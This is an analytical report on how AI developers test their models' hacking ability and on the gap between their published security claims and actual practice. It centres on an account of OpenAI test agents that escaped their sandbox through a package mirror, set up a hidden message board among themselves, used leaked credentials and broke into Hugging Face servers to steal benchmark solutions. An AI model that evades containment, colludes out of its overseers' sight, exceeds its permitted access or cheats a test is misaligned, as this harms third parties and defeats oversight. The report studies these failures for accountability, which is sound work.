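# Stated and actual security practice in AI companies' tests of their models' hacking ability

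## How AI companies test whether their models can hack

Offensive security testing measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test new models this way and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. A company's published safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections they trigger. A system card, published with a model, describes the tests and safeguards for that model. Developers also use evaluation contractors, outside firms that build or run some of the tests. One such firm is Irregular, a security company that works for several developers. The UK government has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

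AI companies began testing their models' hacking ability only recently. Anthropic ran its first such tests in February 2025, on a set of 40 exercises, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 2026 several companies disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations. Since then it has mattered a good deal how closely stated practice (what an organisation tells outsiders about how it tests) matches actual practice (what it configured, monitored, decided and did). To compare the two, a reader needs to know roughly what a test consists of.

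### One test from start to finish

A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from the training of human security specialists. The testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a simulated system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* describes the usual target as a server running specific vulnerable code. In *Cybench* (2024), the set Anthropic started with, every task has a description of the goal, starter files and an evaluator for scoring.

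If the flag is in the customer database of a fictional retailer, the testers first build a web server with a flaw in it, an employee's computer and the database. They then add a machine for the model to work from and put everything inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from other systems and the internet. A sandbox has two boundaries, which are built separately. The first is between the code that the model runs and the physical computer underneath. Virtual machines, which each run their own operating system, enforce this boundary more strictly than containers, which share the host computer's operating system, but they need more computing resources. The second boundary determines which network addresses the model's machine can reach. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face describes a design with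 a fresh container for each run and separate controls for the network.

A language model only produces text. A separate program, often called a harness, runs the commands in that text inside the container and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. OpenAI's containers offered a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages. Packages normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI designed its containers to get them through an internal mirror, a server on the company's own network that fetches packages and passes them on, so that the containers would not need to contact the registries themselves.

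The prompt gives the model its goal and some facts, such as the retailer's name and a network address. It may also describe the limits of the exercise. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AISI test in which the prompt identified the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but gave no explicit rule about using the open internet. In some of Anthropic's tests, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and put no limit on where the model could look for the flag. Such statements influence what a model tries, but they don't block anything, including access to an open network.

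A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says a typical round of pre-release testing involves thousands of simulations or more, across several models, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Scoring at that pace has to be automatic. In Cybench, a model scores 1 if it submits the correct flag. This check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but the score is the same whether the model broke into the retailer's database or got the flag some other way.

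Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the model's reasoning, commands and results. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts in two or three days, so companies can also use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the model's written reasoning and actions and flags dangerous behaviour. People can step in only if this monitoring happens during the run rather than afterwards.

OpenAI's August report is unusually specific about who responds to alerts during these tests. The target is for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI set out these rules after the intrusion. Its earlier chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of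 coding agents and much less on research workloads such as these tests.

### How ExploitGym differs

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly use artificial flaws in small programs. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability in an ordinary program, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, or the core of the Linux operating system. Academics built the benchmark with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The software's maintainers had repaired every flaw before it went into the set.

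The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may do no more than crash the program. The model's task is to write a working exploit that executes code on the target with privileges the model should not have. The target runs separately from the model's machine and holds a newly generated flag that only code with those privileges can reach.

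A captured flag counts only if a second AI agent reads the transcript and judges that the model used the flaw it was given. Within the two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In most of the other cases, the model had found and used a different flaw. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of ability. It also means that strong models often depart from the route their testers had in mind, and anyone designing a sandbox has to plan for that.

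Whoever writes a capture-the-flag challenge normally knows that it can be solved, but many ExploitGym tasks have no known exploit. Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. OpenAI later found that, in its internal tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. A persistent model may therefore spend hours on a task with no legitimate solution.

For their own experiments, Wang and colleagues routed network traffic through a proxy server that allowed only package installation and the download of some build tools. But ExploitGym is a set of tasks, and a company that runs it in-house supplies its own sandbox, as OpenAI did. Readers of a system card can therefore learn little from a benchmark's name about how well the company contained the model.

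### Why companies switch the safeguards off

Customers use a model through several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. In safeguards-off testing, the company removes the filters and monitoring it uses for customers so that it can measure the model's full ability. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on in ExploitGym, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the model never got past reconnaissance. A test with the filters on would have given a score of zero to a model capable of 120 working exploits, and the company would not have known how much it was relying on the filters.

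Models usually keep some restraint in these tests because they still have their safety training, unless the company tests a special "helpful-only" version. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks even with the filters off. But safety training is a weak protection when the prompt itself asks for an attack. The standing instructions that come with a product also seem to restrain models. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. I would not rely on the exact factor, because OpenAI measured it itself after an embarrassing incident, but even a much smaller effect would mean that a bare test setup removes other protections besides the filters.

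Anthropic says such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In ordinary use, an attack on a stranger's system has to get past the model's training, the filters and account monitoring. In a test, the testers remove the filters and ask the model to attack. If it starts attacking a real system, only the sandbox can be relied on to stop it, and if the sandbox fails, only monitoring can limit the damage.

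Monitoring is also weakest in hacking tests. Irregular points out that most existing tools flag the actions these tests are meant to produce. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations in its environments went wrong, usually hundreds of steps in. Software that reads the transcript has to tell an attack on a made-up retailer from an attack on a real one, but the commands may be identical, so the traffic's destination is probably a better signal than its contents.

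### Why testers want realism and a network

Testing a model on a simplified network with no internet access would be safer, but it could understate what the model can do. Irregular builds scenarios from real attack patterns, such as a malicious employee who wants data from a company's production database. It argues that internet access is "at times critical" because real attackers use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* gives similar reasons for allowing internet access in one test: the agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted conditions close to those of a capable human attacker. The report adds that these choices have been common practice.

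The argument has limits, because a model with web access can look up the answer, and its score then measures searching rather than hacking. Wang and colleagues closed their network partly for this reason. Also, if simulated companies routinely look real, a model that reaches a real company's website has little reason to stop.

Some arrangements fall between a sealed network and an open one, such as a package mirror or a store of web pages with rules about what the model may fetch. A company might call any of these "isolated". But the model can reach a mirror that can itself reach the internet, so a sandbox with no direct internet access may still have an indirect route out.

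### Four kinds of public statement

Whether an escape proves a company wrong depends on what the company had claimed. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of fact | "No test machine had internet access in March." | A network log from March with a connection to an outside address |
| Commitment | "From June, we will stop any run that leaves the sandbox." | A record from July of staff who knew about such a run and let it continue |
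| Design intention | "We design our sandboxes to keep models off the internet." | Design documents that provide for open access, or contain no barrier |
| Later assurance | "We have closed the gap, which affected one company." | A later escape through the same gap, or a second affected company |

Statements of design intent are the easiest to misread. A model's escape does not contradict the third example, because a sandbox can fail to do what it was designed to do. Companies can switch from one kind of statement to another within a page. A heading in OpenAI's August report states as fact that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", while the paragraphs under it mostly describe what OpenAI intended the environment to do.

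People can check a commitment only if it includes a date and a definite action. In its post on third-party tests, OpenAI promised to review "in the coming weeks" how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Another escape would not break that promise unless OpenAI also failed to carry out the review. A later assurance is only as reliable as the search it is based on. Irregular wrote that there were "no active issues today" in a post that also described its audit as unfinished.

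### Three gaps between statement and practice

A company may state that its test machines cannot reach the internet, and a model may then reach it anyway. This can happen in at least three ways.

The claim may have been false when the company made it, perhaps because the testers had opened the network on purpose and the person who wrote the statement did not know. A false claim is a deception only if the company knew it was false; otherwise it is an error. The evidence would need to show first the state of the network on the day of the statement, and then what the company's staff knew about it.

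The company may instead have had a sound plan for a closed network but left the network open through a misconfiguration, a setting that makes a system behave differently from its design. Comparing the plan with the actual settings would show this, and a simple connection test before the run might have caught it.

In the remaining case, everyone followed the design, but it was too weak. The network rules worked as written, but the model got out through the package mirror by exploiting a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the software's maker. Checking the settings would not have helped, because they were correct. A design can also become too weak even if nobody changes it. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

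These gaps can overlap. While a misconfiguration goes unnoticed, the company's factual statements about the affected security measures will also be false. If a design includes no check of its own settings, the resulting failure could count as either poor execution or poor design. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A company can correct a false statement in an afternoon and a wrong setting in a day, but if a capable model can defeat the design, the company may have to rebuild it before resuming tests.

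## What the companies had said in writing before July 2026

Most large developers had published a safety framework well before the incidents became public in late July 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve. OpenAI had two frameworks in force. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, undated but online by late May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Meta was on the second version of its own.

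In these documents, OpenAI made few firm promises about where the tests would run, who would monitor them, what would stop them, how it would check its contractors or whether it would disclose an accident.

### Isolation

The plainest claim about isolation is in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is outgoing network traffic. OpenAI stated this as fact and did not exclude tests, so on an ordinary reading the claim covers them. But "by default" allows exceptions, and OpenAI did not say who could approve one. The sentence appears in a table row about insider threats, alongside staff screening and training, so OpenAI was probably thinking of people who might steal or misuse an unreleased model. To contradict the claim, an outsider would need evidence that models ran without a sandbox, or that unrestricted outgoing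 access was the default.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave more detail but committed the company to less. An appendix lists sandboxing, limited internet access and limited credentials as ways to keep a model from taking harmful actions. It also describes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past a deliberately weakened version of the company's security controls. If the model fails, the company has some evidence that the real controls will hold. This would have been a useful check on a test sandbox. But OpenAI said the measures were illustrative and should not be taken as a definitive list, so it could have used none of them without breaking a commitment.

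The framework contains firm security commitments for models that reach the "High" capability level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such models, OpenAI said it "will require" network segmentation, isolation of computing workloads and round-the-clock staff to respond to security alerts. Test machines presumably count as company infrastructure, so these commitments should cover them. But the commitments don't specify what a test machine may contact, and a segmented network can still have a route to the internet.

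OpenAI was much more specific about how capable the tested model should be. It committed to testing at the strongest settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Such tests depend heavily on the sandbox, but OpenAI did not pair these commitments with a requirement for a stronger one. I think this is the most important omission in the framework.

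Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a recommendation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The industry recommendations include compartmentalisation and restrictions inside a company, so that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) has fewer chances to sabotage its work. Anthropic said it expected to keep meeting the criteria in the industry column but could not guarantee it, so a lapse would not break a commitment.

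In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the contractor Irregular described a platform for "controlled simulations on frontier AI models". Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes tests against real phones, databases and networks, suggests that "controlled" means the objective is fixed and the results are repeatable and comparable, as in a controlled experiment. An experiment can be controlled in this sense while its machines have an open connection to the internet, though a reader could easily take the word to mean that the models were contained. The same post mentions sandboxing and network boundaries, but as defences of the target, which the model may have to overcome.

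### Monitoring and grounds for stopping

OpenAI reported in the Frontier Governance Framework that it monitored internally for anomalous activity to identify risks early. This statement, like the one on sandboxing, appears in the passage on insiders. OpenAI gave no figures for the monitoring's coverage or speed. The Preparedness Framework again has more detail, listing examples of possible measures: having one AI system supervise another's actions, requiring a person to approve them, and recording them for later review in a database that can't be edited. OpenAI also mentioned time limits for that review but set none.

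Anthropic had a more ambitious plan to collect logs of all critical development activities in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It called this an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. Anthropic wrote that it would "achieve" this state, which suggests that it had not yet done so. If testing counts as critical development, such a system could have caught a run that left its sandbox. Anthropic sets out such plans more fully in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", though it promised to grade its own progress on them publicly.

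In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, online by 9 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. This finding does not describe the sandbox, but it gave the company a reason to monitor the models closely.

Under OpenAI's rules, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal. The GPT-5.6 card put those models below Critical because they could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in testing, so the rule did not apply to them.

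Even where the rule applies, halting a model's development is a different decision from ending a test that has gone wrong. OpenAI didn't specify in either framework when staff should stop a test. The closest provisions are an urgent procedure for its Safety Advisory Group (an internal body of company leaders) and response teams that contain incidents once someone has found them. OpenAI also normally learns that a model is Critical by testing it, so the most dangerous tests may come before the halt. It partly allowed for this by requiring extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, but in April 2025 it had not yet written down what those safeguards would be.

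### Contractors and disclosure

OpenAI committed to "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers and software libraries" for High models. This commitment appears in a passage about buying trustworthy hardware and software, so it may not cover evaluation contractors, although they are suppliers in the ordinary sense. On outside evaluators specifically, OpenAI said only that it would work with them when a model warranted deeper testing and they were available. It did not promise to inspect their sandboxes or to agree with them on who would monitor a run. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the screening and training of individual contractors, which does not involve checking an outside firm's network.

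Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to examine the company itself. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and aims to have independent parties review them. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. This strengthens outside scrutiny of the company's reasoning about risk, but a reviewer who reads a Risk Report may still never see how a contractor configured its test machines.

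Irregular's public material gave its clients' customers little useful information. In a post of 27 March 2025, Irregular described its evaluation platform as state of the art and said several leading developers were already using it. Outsiders could not test the claim about quality.

All of these companies published test results to some extent. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying. It also promised to publish other facts about a model's development if they were decisive in the decision to deploy. This would cover an accident during a test only if the accident had been decisive. Meta introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, announcing them together with its updated framework and the first report, on its model Muse Spark.

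The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents more directly. In it, OpenAI described a plan for detecting, investigating and containing an AI safety incident. The company would then determine whether the law required a report (a later section covers those duties) and whether other contact with outsiders was "advisable". If a model entered a third party's system during a test and no law required a report, OpenAI could therefore consider disclosure, decide to tell nobody, and still have followed its published procedure.

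The table collects the main claims, with the kinds of statement from the first section and a note of what OpenAI left out.

| Subject | Source | What the company wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, online by May 2026 | Models run in sandboxes, with outgoing traffic restricted "by default" | Report of fact |
| Isolation | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Sandboxing and limited internet access are possible safeguards | Illustration, no commitment |
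| Isolation | Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026 | Companies should compartmentalise and restrict models internally | Recommendation that Anthropic expects to meet |
| Isolation | Irregular, company introduction | Tests are "controlled simulations" | Report of fact, with an ambiguous key word |
| Monitoring | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Internal monitoring looks for anomalous activity | Report of fact |
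| Monitoring | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Central logs of all critical AI development, searched by AI | Plan or goal |
| Stopping | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Development halts at the Critical level until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Commitment; silent on ending a test run |
| Contractors | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Continuous vetting of suppliers for High models | Commitment; silent on evaluators' sandboxes |
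| Disclosure | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Test scope and results published for major deployments | Commitment; silent on accidents during tests |
| Disclosure | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Each incident assessed for legal reporting and other outreach | Description of a procedure; no promise to publish |

### What the frameworks were designed to protect

Companies may have omitted these points because they wrote their frameworks to protect model weights and customer releases. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The texts largely support this explanation. For three of the four capability thresholds in its July policy, Anthropic asked developers to show that people would not become much more likely to cause catastrophe through "product surfaces" or stolen weights, neither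 of which covers a developer's own tests. The Frontier Governance Framework's list of protections also begins with encrypting weights and limiting access to them.

Google's April 2026 revision took a similar direction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address severe risks from high-impact capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that the revision raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers. It also criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework for relying on internal judgment. Stronger security against theft is useful, but it mostly restricts who can get in, and a hacking test also needs controls on what the model can send out.

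The industry's description of threats encourages this focus. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes threat modelling as working out how various "threat actors" might use AI to cause harm. An analyst who starts from that description will think of criminals and hostile states, and can easily overlook a research team running a routine test before a release, because the team has no wish to harm anyone.

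The frameworks also focus on very large harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic gave existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concerns "severe, large-scale outcomes" in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If a model under test breaks into one company and copies some data, the damage is real but far below any of these levels. The companies can fairly reply that they wrote the frameworks to address catastrophes and that ordinary security policies cover the rest. Anthropic stated that its policy was not comprehensive. But the ordinary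 security policies are mostly internal, so the public could not compare them with what happened.

The companies had considered the possibility that models would escape control. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that a highly capable and autonomous hacking model might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". It required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability, but did not say whether a big round of tests counts as such use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defined loss of control to include evasion of a developer's controls. Anthropic worried that a model with wide access inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, and Meta added a section on loss of control.

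So the companies had foreseen the failure, but they expected different victims. OpenAI's warning about sandboxes concerned its own ability to track other risks, while Anthropic's concerned sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Both companies wrote much less about the risk to unrelated businesses that a test machine could reach. A team that based its precautions on these documents would have had little reason to ask whose systems its test network could reach.

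Anthropic's framework may have given hacking less weight than OpenAI's. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, thezvi noted that Anthropic had still not added cyber to its list of risk dimensions, even after building Claude Mythos. The commentary also reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after finding it not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on the key risks, and that the two models had similar hacking ability. Such a finding is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but it is not evidence that the test network was closed.

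### How a company can close a gap by changing the promise

A company whose conduct falls short of a promise can remove the contradiction by improving its conduct or by weakening the promise, but only improving its conduct makes anyone safer. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which did not concern test sandboxes, is an example of a company weakening a promise openly and giving its reasons.

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In practice, this was a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic (2026) dropped this pledge in version 3.0, announced on 24 February. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which apply regardless of what its competitors do, from its recommendations for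 the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint helps only if others join in. The earlier policy had promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. But the danger to society, it argued, depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that it was changing the pledge before this situation had arisen.

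Critics replied that the earlier policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have said so from the start if it had meant to pause only when its competitors accepted similar limits. They regarded the move to a conditional pledge as a very large change. By redrawing limits that had been clear, Anthropic also bore out sceptics' earlier argument that clear limits in a voluntary policy were worth little because the company could change them.

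Anthropic's argument has force if competitors would take the place of a company that paused. But if a pause by a leading developer would put pressure on the others or bring in regulators, Anthropic gave up more than it admitted. The policy's text doesn't show which would happen. The critics' complaint stands even if Anthropic is right about competition, because developers were already competing when it made the original promise, and people may have relied on that promise.

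OpenAI had addressed the same problem with a clause in its Preparedness Framework. The clause says OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. By contrast, Anthropic's commitments to the most ambitious measures in its new policy apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Outsiders will find it easier to hold OpenAI to its version, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the exception.

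OpenAI's strictest rule, the halt its framework requires at the Critical level, was also provisional. The company wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, so the rule might change before OpenAI had to follow it. That plan may be sensible, since nobody in April 2025 knew exactly what such a model would require.

Some revisions do not weaken a promise. Anthropic had met its roadmap goal of launching a set of ambitious security research projects, so in April 2026 it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later the company listed corrections to it, including to mislabelled figures. Outsiders can tell such changes from a weakened promise only if the company keeps a dated record of them. Anthropic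 keeps one for its policy, and OpenAI promised to publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with its reasons. Anyone judging a test from the spring of 2026 has to use the version of the company's policy in force on the day of the run, which for Anthropic could be any of four.

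## OpenAI's isolated test environment and the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its test was responsible. Its staff had already seen a model in training or testing get onto the internet in May, let a suspicious run continue in June, and rebuilt a compromised server in early July.

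Most of the evidence about those decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. There is a second account of the break-in, because Hugging Face used its own logs to reconstruct what happened on its machines. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for what happened inside the company, although researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

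### The intended design

OpenAI ran training and testing jobs on the container platform described earlier, with settings that varied by job. It intended some jobs to run without internet access or tools, while others could do limited browsing or install software. OpenAI hosted the internal package mirror on its own network using Artifactory, a commercial server made by JFrog. Jobs that needed web pages could get them through a web cache, which fetched pages under centrally enforced rules.

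Restricted containers had no direct connection to the internet, but any container that could install packages could connect to a server that did. OpenAI also gave many of these jobs the same Artifactory login, which let an agent (a model running with tools such as a command line) store files on the server that agents in other runs could read.

OpenAI says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It lists the risks it considered as uncontrolled outgoing traffic, contact with forbidden destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. It does not list an attack on the package server itself.

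### What the agents did in April and May

The first known case of an agent writing a file of its own to Artifactory was on 20 April. OpenAI mentions it only in the table of events at the end of its report. Nothing suggests that anyone noticed at the time, so it is hard to call it a warning that staff ignored.

In May the agents began to use the server for their own purposes, at first in training rather than in tests. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, whose task was missing a protein database it needed, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the database. From 13 May more agents found such notes and added their own, until the server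 was working as a message board. The shared login let them do this without exploiting any flaw.

Also on 13 May, an agent with permitted web access searched for the same database on Hugging Face, using a login token a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. On 26 May, agents in another job found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion. But its models were using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face about two months before they broke in, through the web cache, the route OpenAI had approved.

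By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of prohibited internet access. In OpenAI's account, this is when anyone at the company first knew. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or what they decided. The Artifactory route stayed open, and agents sent further requests through it on 4 and 12 June. On 26 June they were sharing instructions for doing so.

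Meanwhile OpenAI started training another model. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of this training to 11 June, 16 days after the first escape through Artifactory, and describes an experimental "highly persistent" model with access to the same server. His source is a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. OpenAI confirms that the research model behind the July events trained while the message board and the route to the internet existed. It later found that agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. They were sometimes rewarded for this, which makes a model more likely to do it again. OpenAI's failure to close the route in May therefore probably helped produce the model that broke into Hugging Face.

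### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

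This was the most important decision in the case. The responders had investigated a formal alert and described the behaviour correctly. They apparently did not know that agents had taken over the server the evening before, since OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July. But they knew enough to see that the agents had gone outside the exercise, because Artifactory was a supporting service and not a target in the test.

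OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company published essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or employees, and the omission matters most here. Perhaps the staff misjudged clear evidence. They may also have thought the word "ExploitGym" was enough to explain the scanning, which is normal in a hacking test. Or they may have had no rule to apply, since neither of OpenAI's frameworks had one for ending a test.

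### Shutdown and restart

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. Together these meant that someone or something had administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, the company brought a rebuilt server online, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

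This was a fast and competent repair of the flaw that the responders had found. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but what they learned on 27 June probably never reached the people who approved the restart, so OpenAI fixed a software flaw and did not address the models' behaviour.

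Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board in another part of the server. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it didn't know about, but it could have let its models attack the rebuilt server before using it for real tests, which it does not report doing. Such a trial would have been much like the "canary evaluations" in its Preparedness Framework.

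### The intrusion

On 9 July an agent tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached it through Artifactory. Agents in several runs had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. They found exposed user credentials and used them together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. At 16:07 on 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked servers). In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

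The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and for working with other agents, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part. OpenAI sells customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with more safeguards.

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July. The replay starts two days before OpenAI's dates for the compromise because it includes the agents' activity in an outside computing environment that they used as a base. The number of actions rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

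Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told the magazine that whenever the agent sent a potentially destructive request to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the action. Nothing in OpenAI's environment would have prevented the agent from requesting the real action.

The two companies' accounts fit together well, but this is weaker confirmation than it might seem because they were investigating jointly by then, according to Kumari's *Decoded*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists Hugging Face's later corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the part played by third parties. The only customer content the agents reached was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets, according to Shivam's summary of the findings in *How OpenAI's rogue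 AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI's report also lists private material from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, so the exact extent of the agents' access remains a little unclear.

There is less doubt about the motive. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI, which had the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, also concluded that the models were looking for answers to copy.

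### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face found the intruder first, with software that uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

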